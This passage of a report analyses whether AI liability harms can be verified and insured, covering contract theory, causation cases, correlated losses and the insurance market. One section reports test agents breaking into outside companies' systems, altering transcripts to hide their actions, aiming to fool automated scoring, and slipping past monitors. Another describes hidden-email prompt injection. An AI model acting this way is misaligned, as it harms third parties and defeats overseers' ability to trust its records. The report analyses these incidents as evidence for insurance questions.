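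| | Did the event happen? | What caused it? | How large was the loss? | How careful was the insured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Interest-rate swap** | A public body or market publishes the rate | Not needed | A formula gives the payment | Not needed |
| **Corporate default** | Usually public, and an industry panel decides doubtful cases | Not needed | An auction of the company's debt sets the payment | Not needed |
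| **Hurricane bond with a weather trigger** | A weather agency measures the storm | Not needed | A formula gives the payment | Not needed |
| **Data breach** | Computer logs, if the victim kept them and noticed | Investigators can often trace it, though a supplier may share the blame | Repair bills are clear, lost business is not | Insurers ask about security and may check after a claim |
| **AI harm** | Sometimes obvious, sometimes unnoticed for months | Often disputed, since people and other software act between the model and the harm | Ranges from a repair bill to a jury award | Mostly in the developer's own records |

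The three financial contracts are easy to settle largely because they leave out the difficult questions. The company that receives $1 million under the swap doesn't have to show that it lost anything or explain why rates rose. An AI liability policy can't easily leave out such questions, because it is meant to pay what the developer owes a particular victim, and that depends on cause, damage and often how careful the developer was.

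Data breaches are the closest comparison in the table. Like AI harms, they can go unnoticed and involve several companies, yet insurers cover them. But a breach investigator usually traces an intruder's path through computers. Someone investigating an AI harm may have to find out why a model produced one answer instead of another, and what a person would have done without that answer.

Schrand and Unal give a list, compiled by Petzel in 1989, of five conditions that successful futures contracts have met. Futures are standard contracts, traded on an exchange, that fix a price today for a later date. Interest rates pass all five conditions, while AI model failures pass perhaps one:

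- **A lot of money has to be at risk.** This is true of interest rates, and may be true of AI liability as well.
- **The contract has to reflect that risk accurately.** A company's borrowing costs move closely with market rates. The number of AI failures across the whole industry would tell one developer little about its own next lawsuit.
- **Nobody should be able to manipulate it.** A single borrower can hardly move a market that trades trillions of dollars a day, but a developer can lower its count of failures by reporting fewer of them.
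- **Traders need a regular source of information.** Rates are public every working day. News of AI failures arrives irregularly, and the developer often hears it first.
- **The market has to serve its users better than the alternatives do.** A deployer worried about a faulty model would probably prefer an indemnity or a policy that pays its actual loss.

Firms can also transfer risk outside exchanges. Schrand and Unal note that a firm can always get a custom contract at a price, though it pays extra for negotiation and for the risk that the other side can't pay. An AI liability policy is such a contract, so its buyer has to bear the cost of proof in some form.

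### Paying to check claims

Robert Townsend worked out how that cost should shape a contract in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). One party knows how things turned out, and the other can find out only by paying for a check. Applied to insurance, the argument goes as follows:

1. If the insurer never checks, the policyholder will report whatever loss brings the largest payment. The payment without a check therefore has to be the same whatever the policyholder reports.
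2. To pay more for bigger losses, the insurer has to check them.
3. Checks cost money, so the insurer should save them for losses that would hurt the policyholder most.

The result is a policy with a deductible. The policyholder bears small losses, and the insurer investigates and pays only when losses exceed a threshold. Ordinary loans work similarly. The lender collects fixed payments and looks closely at the borrower's finances only after a default.

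Investigations of AI harm can be expensive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that it used about $400,000 of AI computing at list prices to review about a week of one incident in July 2026, not counting people's time. That cost would add 80 percent to a $500,000 claim but less than 1 percent to a $50 million claim. By Townsend's reasoning, insurance policies for complicated AI failures should have high deductibles, and developers should expect to cover small claims themselves.

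Townsend also considered checking claims at random, which can be cheaper if the penalty for lying is severe. But his model assumes that a check reveals the truth. An insurer could spend $400,000 on a chatbot death and still not know whether the chatbot caused it, and a higher deductible would not solve that problem.

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) shows that a contract meant to reward care the other party can't see should use any signal that adds information about care beyond what the outcome reveals. Suppose a serious incident happens in a given year to 1 percent of careful developers and 3 percent of careless ones. An auditor also finds missing test records at 5 percent of the careful developers and 50 percent of the careless ones. An insurer initially thinks one developer in five is careless, which is odds of 1 to 4.

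- After an incident, the odds are 3 to 4, so the chance that the developer is careless is about 43 percent.
- After the audit finds missing records, with no incident, the odds are 10 to 4, or about 71 percent.
- After both, the odds are 30 to 4, or about 88 percent, provided the two signals are independent for developers of each type.

In this example, missing records are better evidence of carelessness than the incident is. A premium that depends on the records would encourage care more than one that rises only after accidents, and it would let the insurer act before anyone gets hurt. By the same logic, the premium should not depend on noise. The size of a jury award for an injury is weak evidence of how well the developer tested its model, so raising the premium in line with the award would mostly penalize the developer for bad luck.

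But the signal itself has to be verifiable. It can also become uninformative once money depends on it, because a developer might keep perfect records of very easy tests.

### Paying the actual loss or paying on an index

Insurers can avoid much of the checking by paying on an index, as hurricane bonds do. The contract names a trigger, the event or measurement that obliges the insurer or investor to pay, so nobody has to measure the policyholder's loss. This also reduces moral hazard, because a developer whose payment doesn't depend on its own loss keeps every dollar it saves by preventing harm, as long as it can't influence the index.

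The drawback is basis risk, the chance that the payment differs from the actual loss. Jamaica had a $150 million hurricane bond, arranged by the World Bank, when Hurricane Beryl badly damaged the island in July 2024. The storm's air pressure did not fall far enough to meet the trigger, so the bond paid nothing. In October 2025, the much stronger Hurricane Melissa triggered the full payout.

Basis risk can be large even when an index seems to follow losses well. If a firm's loss has a correlation of ρ with the index, the best possible hedge leaves this fraction of the original standard deviation:

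√(1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.8, the firm still has 60 percent of its risk. It needs a correlation of about 0.87 to remove half.

An index could work quite well for some AI losses. A deployer that loses sales whenever a model goes offline could buy cover that pays a fixed amount per hour of outage, since an outside monitor can measure the hours. Counts of AI incidents in the news are a worse index because they depend on what journalists hear about. Test scores are also risky as an index, since a developer can train a model to do well on a particular test.

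Index-based payments are a poor fit for injuries to third parties. A developer owes whatever the court awards, so a fixed payment of $5 million for any listed incident would be too much if the award were $1 million and far too little if it were $1 billion. Victims also have no reason to accept an index-based payment when the law entitles them to their actual damages. Investors who don't want to judge individual claims may still prefer an index, which is why the choice of trigger matters for proposals to sell catastrophe bonds for AI.

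### Hard cases

#### A suicide after long chatbot use

The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI, a case mentioned in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. They say the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Both sides rely on the same transcripts, which show what the model wrote but not what would have happened without it.

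A civil court normally asks whether it is more likely than not that the defendant's conduct led to the harm. In some US cases about toxic chemicals, courts have looked for a relative risk above 2, meaning that exposed people get the disease more than twice as often as others. The reason is a simple formula for the chance that exposure caused a given case, where RR is the relative risk:

(RR − 1) / RR

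Suppose that among 100,000 heavy chatbot users, 10 suicides would be expected without the chatbot, and 15 happen. The relative risk is 1.5, so the chance that the chatbot caused any one death is a third. If statistics were the only evidence, all 15 families would lose in court, although five of the deaths would not have happened without the chatbot. If 25 people died, the chance would be 60 percent and all 25 families would win, including ten whose relatives would have died anyway.

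An insurer could budget for the five extra deaths without identifying them, but a court has to decide each case. Transcripts can make a case stronger or weaker than it would be on statistics alone. For example, a case is stronger if the model encouraged a plan minutes before the death.

The statistics would also be hard to collect. People in distress may talk to chatbots more, so heavy users could have a higher suicide rate even if chatbots did no harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was over a million people a week. Some of them would have died whatever the chatbot wrote, and it may have helped others stay alive.

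#### A bug written by a coding agent

Software has better records, since most companies keep a history of every change to their code and who submitted it. Engineers can therefore often run the program with and without the agent's change to see whether the fault disappears, which comes close to directly testing what would have happened without the agent.

Deciding whose fault the bug was is harder. The agent may run on one company's model inside another company's product, and an employee of the deployer may have approved the change. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, notes that there are few precedents on who pays for harm by AI agents, partly because the developer and the user both shape a model's behavior. An investigator may also be unable to reproduce the mistake by rerunning the model, because models can give different answers to the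 same request and the developer may have retired the version that wrote the bug.

It may be unclear when a fault that builds up slowly occurred. Help Net Security asked Halbreich about a customer who discovers that output has been deteriorating unnoticed for 18 months. He explained that errors and omissions policies typically cover claims made during the policy period but may exclude errors from before a set date. If the insurer decides that the claim is related to one from an earlier period, it can treat them as a single claim, and the current policy may not pay. The company might then have to prove when the error occurred, even though nobody noticed it at the time.

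#### Help given to a weapon maker

On January 1, 2025, a soldier blew up a truck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, killing himself and injuring seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. OpenAI said the model's responses had contained publicly available information and warnings against illegal activity.

The explosion and the attacker's use of the model are well established, so a claim against the developer would depend on whether the model made a difference. All the information it gave him may have been in a library, but the model could have saved him weeks of searching. Researchers can give one group of volunteers a model and another group only the internet, then compare their progress. This measures how much a model helps people on average, but an individual attacker may have needed more help or none.

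Some cases would leave no record. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so its developer never sees the conversation. A company that runs its own model and keeps logs may therefore be easier to sue than one that gives its model away, even if the downloaded model is more dangerous.

#### The intrusions by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The case shows what a victim can and cannot prove from its own records. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion itself and reconstructed it from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it did not know which model was responsible.

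OpenAI held the evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. An internal alert followed two days later, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. It announced this the next day. OpenAI later brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its account (OpenAI, 2026).

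OpenAI also asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to review what the agents did from July 7 to 13. The reviewers received about 1,300 transcripts, including some that agents had altered to hide their actions. They couldn't rerun the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, but they still corrected an important part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI had first said that the agents broke in to get the answers to a test. The reviewers found that the agents could already produce answers and broke in mainly to learn how to fool the automated scoring.

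There is also some evidence about care, mostly from OpenAI itself. The company deliberately ran the test without the safeguards it uses for public models, and it acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The size of the loss is less clear. Hugging Face rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and hired forensic specialists, but it did not state the cost of the damage in its disclosure, and it was still checking whether customers' data was affected.

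OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. It found that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic managed to reach two of the three. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so neither could have sued or made a claim before Anthropic contacted them.

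Anthropic's first review also missed a fourth intrusion, which the company reported in September. It had happened in January and exposed someone's personal information, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used its own model Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious.

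Anthropic's view of the cause changed too. In July it described the intrusions as closer to an operational failure, because a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. By September it also blamed the models, which had interpreted evidence in ways that justified their actions and had been reckless in pursuing the task. The change could affect who pays, since a setup error might make the outside company that built the tests partly liable, while a flaw in the model suggests that Anthropic is mainly liable.

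Someone suing over these intrusions would have unusually good evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic were running the models and kept detailed transcripts. When a deployer runs an agent, the records may be split among several companies that each have a reason to blame the others.

### Financial measures also fail

One could object that financial contracts don't rest on perfect proof either. LIBOR, for decades the benchmark interest rate for contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars, was based on banks' estimates of their borrowing costs. Traders persuaded colleagues to submit false estimates that would make their bets pay off. In 2012, Barclays agreed to pay US and British authorities about $450 million over its part in this.

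Defaults can also be disputed or staged. On March 1, 2012, the industry panel that rules on credit default swaps decided that Greece's debt restructuring did not yet count as a default. Eight days later, after Greece had forced reluctant bondholders to accept losses, the panel ruled that a default had occurred. In 2018 the homebuilder Hovnanian deliberately missed an interest payment as part of a financing deal with GSO, an arm of the investment firm Blackstone. GSO had bought credit default swaps that would pay if Hovnanian defaulted. A hedge fund that had sold such swaps sued, and the case was settled.

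A contract can work without perfect verification. Markets used LIBOR for years while traders were manipulating it, partly because false estimates usually moved the rate by only a tiny fraction of a percentage point. Regulators eventually steered markets toward rates calculated from actual transactions, which are harder to fake.

Errors in AI records can be proportionally far larger. Anthropic's count of intrusions rose from zero to three because the company decided to look, and to four because it looked further. Contract payments tied to that count would have depended mostly on how hard Anthropic searched. The replacement of LIBOR suggests basing payments on records that the interested party can't easily change.

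### Making AI harms easier to prove

Good logs are the obvious first step in verifying AI harms. A log is more useful if the AI agent cannot edit it and someone other than the developer has a copy. However, people who confide in a chatbot may not want a company to keep the record for years in case of a lawsuit.

According to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, METR wants independent researchers to have more than logs after a serious incident. They would be able to run the models involved, interview staff and study the training data, and a full investigation could take weeks or months. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers encourage or require a forensic report before settling a major claim. An insurer could also require the developer to keep a working copy of the model, since nobody can test an explanation of its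 behavior without one.

AI will probably have to do much of the checking. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of getting AI to do a task is falling much faster than the cost of having people check it. They expect AI checkers to give false confidence because such checkers share blind spots with the systems they check. There is already some evidence for this. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the records of its own intrusions, the ones that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the most worrying case, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the target was a simulation.

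Incident reports would help insurers estimate how often things go wrong. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. In the United States, a White House task force has told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and its head, Jay Clayton, says the task force is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and an anonymous, voluntary database for the rest, modeled on NASA's for aviation. It also cites the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice data and used it to improve practice, contributing to a sharp fall in deaths.

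However, reporting incidents can penalize honest developers. A developer that searches 481 million transcripts will find more incidents than one that searches none, and each incident it reports may help a plaintiff. An insurer that charged by the number of reported incidents would encourage developers to stop searching. Holmström's principle suggests giving developers credit for searching, which an auditor can confirm.

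Audits mainly help to prove that a company took care. According to CSIS, insurers can't see which models their clients run or whether the controls those clients describe exist. It wants governments to license independent organizations to check. Insurers may be too trusting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

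An audit means little unless the auditor has a standard to check against. One example is AIUC-1, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's standard for AI agents, which combines a review of a company's controls with technical testing of the agent. The company has an obvious interest in its own standard, but the approach has a good precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Audits are less useful for showing what caused a particular harm, since a developer can pass every check and still have a model that injures someone.

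Insurers can also test a system before covering it by running it through many simulated tasks, then use the failure rate to set the premium. Munich Re insures an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, according to CSIS. Testing may suit AI better than relying on past claims, which go out of date quickly.

Tests with copyrighted text show why an insurer might want to do this separately for each model. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to get four commercial models to reproduce whole books. They recovered about 96 percent of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70 percent from Grok 3 and 4 percent from GPT-4.1. The figures don't strictly rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each and had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1.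 But all four were leading models in 2025, and an insurer that charged the same price to cover leaks from each would probably have badly mispriced some.

Tests are much less informative about rare failures. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, an insurer can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 such tests, the rate could still be nearly one in a thousand. The insurer would need about three million tests without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million. Even then, a model that handles a billion conversations could fail in nearly a thousand of them.

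The tests also have to resemble the situations in which the model will fail. Anthropic had tested its models before the intrusions, but never on a hacking exercise that could not be solved within its limits and gave conflicting evidence about whether the targets were real. When Anthropic later built such an exercise, the model behind the most worrying intrusion took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Those rates would have been very useful to an insurer, but nobody thought to run the test until after the harm had happened.

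## Which AI liabilities insurers can cover

Insurers need losses that are accidental, limited in size and mostly unrelated to one another, and buyers who will pay enough. They don't need perfect tests or complete evidence. For example, they covered ships long before anyone could forecast a storm. AI liabilities vary widely in how well they meet insurers' conditions. Insurers already cover some of them, but developers may be unable to buy cover for others at any price.

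### Criteria of insurability

The usual test of insurability is the nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982). Five concern the losses: whether they happen at random, how often they happen, their maximum size, their average size, and how much more the policyholder knows than the insurer. Two concern the market: whether premiums are adequate and whether cover limits are acceptable. The last two are whether the cover is consistent with public policy and whether the law permits it.

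Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, use a shorter list of six criteria for AI:

1. Losses happen by chance.
2. The insurer can estimate how likely and how large they are.
3. One policyholder's loss is independent of another's.
4. The largest possible loss has a bound.
5. Some premium is acceptable to both sides.
6. The policyholder doesn't cause the loss on purpose, and moral hazard is small.

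The two lists give different results. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry think tank, applied Berliner's nine criteria to generative AI. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three, had trouble with five and passed one. CSIS names maximum loss and information asymmetry as two of the failures, but gives the third as loss frequency in one place and average loss in another. Leung and colleagues judge that hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true, meets all six of their criteria.

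The two verdicts differ largely because they cover different risks. The Geneva Association rated generative AI as a whole, including faulty code that could disrupt many services at once. Leung and colleagues rated separate kinds of failure and assumed that a contract or policy limit would cap each loss. A frontier AI developer faces both separate mistakes and large shared failures. Leung and colleagues are also rather generous on the fifth criterion, treating pricing as feasible because several insurers quote a price. Those quotes show only that insurers will sell small policies, not that the prices are right.

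### Chance, estimates and price

The first criterion rules out some uncertain losses, such as copyright claims over training data. Nobody knows how a court will rule on these claims, but the developer chose what to copy. An insurer that covered past copying would be insuring the developer against a court's ruling on facts the developer already knows.

A company can also set up an AI agent in a way that makes an eventual loss very likely. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combined ability to see private data, read text written by strangers, and send messages to the outside world. A stranger can hide instructions in an email that tell such an agent to send the data out. Leung and colleagues think the company should remove one of the three abilities before seeking insurance, and that insurers should check for the combination before offering cover.

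Estimating losses, the second criterion, is difficult because they vary so much, though CSIS's examples overstate the problem. They range from 812 Canadian dollars, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over the copying of books. An insurer would price these two kinds of claim separately, and the range within each would be narrower.

But a few huge claims can still account for most of the losses from a single type of claim. Suppose an insurer has paid 1,000 claims of $10,000 each, and the next one is for $1 billion. The average rises from $10,000 to about $1 million, so premiums based on the first 1,000 claims would have been about 100 times too low.

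Insurers may also be unable to examine the most capable models. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models because of their hacking ability. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that such restrictions leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk," according to CSIS.

The fourth criterion, a bound on the loss, is the easiest for an insurer to meet because the insurer can put a limit in the policy. Munich Re's $50 million limit would have covered about 3 percent of Anthropic's copyright settlement.

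Agreeing on a price is harder when the developer and insurer disagree about the risk. Suppose a developer sees a 1 percent chance each year of a claim that would use up a $50 million policy. The insurer has little data and thinks the chance could be anything from 1 to 10 percent. If the insurer settles on 6 percent, it needs $3 million a year before expenses, while the developer expects to get back only $500,000 a year. A developer that trusts its own estimate will probably refuse. If it accepts, the insurer may wonder whether the developer knows something that makes a claim more likely.

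Deployers seem to want cover. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90 percent said they would value insurance for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent extra for it. The association calls the second figure surprisingly high and advises caution about it. Demand was stronger among firms that had suffered severe AI failures. This could be adverse selection, although a careful firm might also want insurance after a bad experience.

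### The bar on insuring wilful acts

People generally cannot insure themselves against harm they cause on purpose. Otherwise someone could buy a policy, commit the wrong and leave the insurer to pay the victim. Under the insurance law of California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, an insurer is not liable for a loss the policyholder wilfully caused, whatever the policy promises, but it still has to pay for ordinary negligence. Standard general liability policies also exclude injuries the policyholder expected or intended.

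The simplest AI example is what regulators call AI-washing, when a company lies to investors about its use of AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced AI-washing cases against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Leung and colleagues found no insurer that openly offers to cover it, and they point out that liability insurance has never covered deliberate lies.

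It's less clear whether insurance covers a developer that releases a model with a known flaw. Suppose internal tests show that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in 100,000 conversations, and the developer releases it anyway because it thinks the benefits are greater. Over a billion conversations, the developer can expect about 10,000 dangerous answers. It doesn't want any of them, just as carmakers don't want the crash deaths they know will happen. Courts would most likely call this negligence at worst, which is insurable. But if managers had rejected a cheap fix identified in the tests, an insurer would have a better argument for refusing to pay.

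Some states, including California and New York, also bar insurance from paying punitive damages, which are more likely when a company knew of a danger. In copyright cases, if the owner chooses statutory damages, US courts can normally award up to $30,000 for each infringed work, but up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A developer may therefore lose its insurance in the cases where it owes the most.

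A claim for failing to stop someone else's attack doesn't raise the same problem, because the developer may only have been careless about its safeguards, and a policy could cover that.

Break-ins by AI agents acting on their own are harder to classify, because the agent may have pursued the break-in step by step although nobody at the company intended it. Courts have hardly begun to consider whose intention counts. A policy's wording could also determine whether the loss is covered before a court reaches that question. CSIS describes advice to corporate security chiefs to check how their cyber and technology policies define "user." If the definition includes only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover what a rogue agent does.

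### Correlated losses

Independence, the third criterion, matters most for the size of the market. Pooling works because a bad year for one policyholder is usually an ordinary year for the others. Suppose an insurer sells n policies, each loss has a standard deviation of s, and any two losses have a correlation of r. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is easier to add up. Each of the n losses adds s² to the variance of the total. Each loss also varies together with the other n − 1, which adds rs² for each of n(n − 1) pairings. Dividing the sum by n² gives the variance of the average loss per policy:

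s²[(1 − r)/n + r]

The first term shrinks as the insurer sells more policies, but the second does not. With 10,000 policies and no correlation, the standard deviation of the average is 1 percent of s, so the insurer can predict its costs well. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about 32 percent of s, and it would still be about 32 percent with a million policies.

If thousands of firms use the same model, their losses could easily have a correlation of 0.1. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance a year of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect about 100 a year, totaling $1 billion, and will hardly ever see more than 130.

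Now suppose that all the firms use the same model, which develops a serious fault in one year out of 100. Each firm has a 0.7 percent chance of a loss in a normal year and a 32 percent chance in the bad year. A firm's average chance is still about 1 percent, but the correlation between any two firms' losses is now about 0.1. The insurer pays about $700 million in a normal year and about $32 billion in the bad one.

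The insurer would have trouble learning this from experience, because there is an 82 percent chance that 20 years of records would not include a bad year. Without one, the business would look very profitable.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows how often a widely used model will fail this badly. But Leung and colleagues mention three ways it could happen: an update that makes a model wrong about a certain kind of question, a security hole in the servers that run it, and a regulator's order to take it off the market.

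In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks. Insurers paid the resulting claims without lasting trouble, partly because a crashed computer is usually quick to repair. An AI model that gave subtly wrong medical advice for months could do much more damage before anyone noticed.

Insurers can't reduce the correlation between policyholders' losses much by choosing their customers carefully. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three providers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. Even if an insurer splits its 10,000 policyholders evenly among three providers whose faults are unrelated, the average correlation falls only to about 0.03, and the standard deviation of the average loss is still about 18 percent of s, the standard deviation of a single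 policyholder's loss.

An insurer can also balance AI against unrelated risks such as shipping and earthquakes, which lets it cover a frontier developer even though there are too few of them to form their own pool. A $50 million policy for OpenAI is then one modest risk among thousands. But the insurer's other customers use AI too. *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*, in Risk & Insurance, describes an industry report warning that one AI failure could cause losses for thousands of policyholders under several kinds of insurance at once. The insurer might then have to pay OpenAI's claim in the same month as claims from hospitals, law firms and banks.

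Aon's Kevin Kalinich drew the same distinction in remarks to the Financial Times. As Leung and colleagues summarize it, insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one company, but they cannot easily price an AI provider's mistake that spreads to many companies.

### A map of 55 threats and 26 insurance products

Leung and colleagues compared 55 threats with 26 insurance items to find out which AI losses insurers say they will cover. They took most of the threats from lists that security specialists maintain and added a few of their own, such as dependence on a small number of models. The insurance items were 14 products that explicitly cover AI, six ordinary types of policy, such as cyber and directors' and officers' cover, and six sets of exclusions.

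This gave 1,430 combinations. Three people independently coded each one from public documents, and AI models helped find sources and check consistency. The coders marked a combination as affirmative if the insurer said it covered the threat, excluded if it said it didn't, and silent if the policy could be read either way. When they could not agree, they chose the more cautious code.

Insurers had taken no visible position on 969 of the combinations. Of the other 461, 53 percent were affirmative, 28 percent silent and 20 percent excluded. From these results, Leung and colleagues sort AI threats into four tiers:

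| Tier | Examples | What decides the tier |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Insurers openly cover it** | Hallucination, copyright infringement, bias, a model that slowly gets worse as conditions change | Most losses are separate, and several insurers quote a price |
| **2. Ordinary policies may or may not pay** | Staff who use unapproved AI tools, attackers who run up a company's computing bill | Policies do not mention the threat, so the wording and the facts decide |
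| **3. Some insurers exclude it** | Mistakes in building designs that AI produced | Insurers chose not to cover it in certain policies, though others might |
| **4. Outside ordinary private insurance** | The lethal trifecta, AI-washing, failure of a model that many firms use | The company should fix the setup first, the act was deliberate, or too many losses come at once |

Insurers tend to specialize. Munich Re concentrates on models that perform below a promised level, Tokio Marine Kiln and CFC on intellectual property, and Coalition on the costs of responding to deepfakes. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the failure of a model shared by many insurers' customers. They consider such a failure the only really new problem in the fourth tier.

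The map's main weakness is that it records what insurers say in public, not what they pay. If a product page mentioned hallucination, the coders counted it as covered without seeing the contract. Leung and colleagues therefore treat their count of affirmative cover as an upper bound. The map also gives every product equal weight, whatever its coverage limit, and some of the 55 threats overlap.

A follow-up by several of the same researchers suggests that insurers may not be covering the most common problems. They compared the map with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered gradual decline in a model's performance, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. However, gradual decline rarely makes the news, so a list of public incidents is likely to miss it.

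Another map shows much less coverage. The Geneva Association reproduced an analysis, adapted from work by Aon, of 14 AI risks under eight ordinary types of insurance. CSIS counted 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded and only 13 as fully available. This is partly because the map omits specialist products, which account for most of the coverage in the other map. It also includes many pairings that nobody would expect to be covered, such as patent infringement under a general liability policy.

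### The market in late 2026

#### Cover for the developers

According to CSIS, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged by Aon. That would pay at most a fifth of a settlement as large as Anthropic's copyright settlement.

Specialist AI policies have smaller limits, and most of them suit deployers better than frontier developers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and Munich Re each offer up to $50 million, and Armilla offers up to $25 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal, according to the Hindustan Times, that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. He would profit from that demand, but the companies' behavior supports his claim. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captive insurers,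 and EconoFact notes that some AI companies have thought about setting aside investors' money to pay claims.

A developer may still have good reasons to buy a small policy. Insurers often test a model before they cover it, so a policy can help reassure investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the risk. Companies that control their own models can also be easier to insure. Axa XL's generative AI cover, introduced in October 2024, is for companies that develop or run their own models, not those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

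Anthropic told investors in its registration statement, quoted by National Law Review, that insurers may lack the "capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic AI incident. More capital would fix only the lack of capacity. Anthropic also warned that its existing insurance may not be enough for claims arising from misuse, its models' own behavior or high-risk uses, and that it may be unable to buy AI cover on reasonable terms. OpenAI's experience suggests that Anthropic isn't exaggerating these limits.

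#### Silent cover and exclusions

Most AI cover is still silent, and Aon estimates that silent cover accounts for more than 90 percent of insured AI risk. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, the same figure appears in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, but Aon employees helped write that report, so the two figures are probably a single estimate. Many buyers do not seem to realize how uncertain silent cover is. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60 percent of medium and large firms believed their insurance already covered generative AI.

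Insurers have begun to remove that cover. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy forms for US insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI in July 2025, and they took effect in January 2026. There are three versions for general liability policies:

- CG 40 47, the broadest, excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation and some copyright claims.
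- CG 40 48 excludes only advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and finished work.

Verisk's exclusion forms define generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses," according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*. That definition covers almost everything a frontier developer sells. Joseph Lam of Verisk told Reuters (2025) that the company wrote the exclusions after customers said generative AI tends to present unique risks. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

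Some insurers have written broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley's excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the insurer could try to avoid paying a claim just because the plaintiff mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Small differences in wording also matter, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An exclusion for claims "for" AI errors is fairly narrow, while one for claims "arising out of" AI could apply when AI played only a minor part.

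An often-repeated figure is that insurers have filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, traces it to Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors. Trades Coverage searched state records up to July 31, 2026, and found 4,078 entries for such exclusions, of which 2,369 were already in force. These figures count state-level records rather than insurers, so a company that filed the same form in 40 states would presumably appear many times.

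An insurer may also not be using an exclusion it has filed. AIG adopts Verisk's forms automatically and has said it has no current plans to apply this one. The filings show that insurers want the option, and state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of requests for AI exclusions, according to a report in The Information cited by CSIS. It could take several rounds of renewals to see how many customers lose cover.

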